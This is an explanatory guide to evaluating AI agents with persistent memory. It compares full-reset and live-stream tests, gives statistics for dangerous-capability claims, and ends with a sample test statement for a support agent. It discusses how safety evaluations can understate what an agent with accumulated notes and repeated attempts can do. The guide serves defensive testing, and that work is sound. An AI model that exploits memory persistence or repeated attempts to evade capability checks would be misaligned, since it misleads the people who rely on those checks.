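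Anthropic recommends in its guide to evaluations that the agent in a test should work in roughly the same way as the one in production, and that each attempt should start from a clean environment. These principles don't conflict for an agent without memory. An agent with memory can satisfy both in a frozen-memory test that uses a realistic memory. To capture later learning and the damage that builds up in the environment, the evaluator also needs a live-stream test without resets.

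Full resets are the right choice for comparing models, checking whether a software update broke something, and estimating how an agent performs for a new user. Realistic persistence is the right choice for predicting performance after months of use, choosing between memory systems, and deciding how often to clean up an agent's notes.

Reporting both kinds of score takes more testing but can change a decision. Suppose support agent A passes 62% of tickets after a full reset and 71% with the memory it has built over 200 tickets, while agent B passes 66% after a reset and 60% with its memory. A company that needs help for one busy weekend should prefer B, and one that will keep the agent for a year should prefer A. If only one score were published, one of these companies would probably choose the wrong agent. B's developer can also tell from the two scores that the problem is the agent's memory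 rather than its model.

### Claims that a system lacks a dangerous capability

A developer may want to show that its agent can't do something dangerous, such as breaking into a protected network without human help. Average performance in typical use is weak evidence for this, because the claim is about the most the system could do. The test should allow as much persistence as the deployment permits, including saved notes and programs, long streams and repeated attempts.

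The product's default settings may allow far less persistence than the maximum customers can set up. If a developer sells access to a model through an API, customers can attach their own memory stores and copy a skill library from one account to another. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't limit persistence at all. In either case, a test with memory off would support only the claim that the system fails without memory.

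Even without memory, an agent with a 2% chance of success in each episode has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Memory can also raise the chance of success on each attempt. If the agent learned enough from each failure to add 0.2 percentage points to its next chance, the chance of at least one success in those 50 attempts would be about 97%.

Failing every fresh attempt doesn't rule out success over a series of attempts. If an agent fails all 50 fresh attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is still about 5.8%, and at that rate another 50 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Even if the agent never learns, the evaluator would need about 2,920 fresh failures in a row to bring the upper limit on its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts below 5%.

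For nearly the same cost, the evaluator could run 59 separate streams of 50 attempts (2,950 in total) and let the agent keep its memory within each stream. If all 59 streams fail, the upper limit on the chance that a stream contains a success is again just below 5%. The attempts within a stream don't have to be independent, because the evaluator counts whole streams. Streams are therefore a better use of the budget when the deployed agent can learn from its failures. The result applies only to 50-attempt streams with the tasks and harness used in the test.

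More memory doesn't always make an agent more capable, because bad notes can keep it from finding a solution. An attacker can delete those notes or restore an earlier copy of the memory. The evaluator should also test fresh agents, save several checkpoints from the streams, and base the claim on the strongest result after confirming it with new attempts. One confirmed success disproves a claim that the agent can't do the task.

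A score of zero may also come from a faulty test. According to Anthropic's guide, when a current model fails every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. The guide recommends a reference solution to show that the task is possible. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a harmless benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed problems with the tasks and scoring and used a less restrictive harness. An error of that size in a test for a dangerous capability could make a system that has the capability appear safe.

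Results from tests with maximum persistence shouldn't be treated as a forecast of how often harm will occur, since most users won't let an agent attempt the same attack 50 times. But a developer still can't claim on those grounds that the system is unable to cause the harm, because one determined user is enough. A developer that wipes memory every day and blocks repeated attempts can make a narrower claim about the system with those limits in place. It then has to show that users can't get around the limits, and it has to repeat the test whenever the limits change.

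Leaked answers can create a false alarm, so the evaluator should read the record of any success. But if the agent discovered a method itself in an earlier episode and saved it, reusing that method is part of what the deployed system can do.

### A statement to publish with the score

A persistence rule can fit in one paragraph. This example describes an invented test of a support agent:

> The evaluator tested version 3.1 of the agent on December 1, 2026, with the model, harness and memory software fixed. Each run began with an empty memory store and the same order database, and covered 200 tickets from 40 simulated customers. The conversation ended after each ticket, but the database and the agent's notes and skills carried over. The agent could read company rules and its notes on the current customer, but not its notes on other customers. Only the agent could write notes, and it received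 no scores or reference answers. Background memory updates finished before the next ticket began, and no memories expired. The evaluator completed 12 runs, three in each of four random ticket orders. After ticket 200, the evaluator froze the memory and tested the agent on 100 held-out tickets, restoring the database and the frozen memory before each one. The agent passed an average of 71% of these tickets, ranging from 66% to 75% across runs. With a full reset before each ticket, it passed 62% of the same tickets. Before the scored runs, the evaluator planted markers in the notes, skills and database, and none reappeared after a reset.
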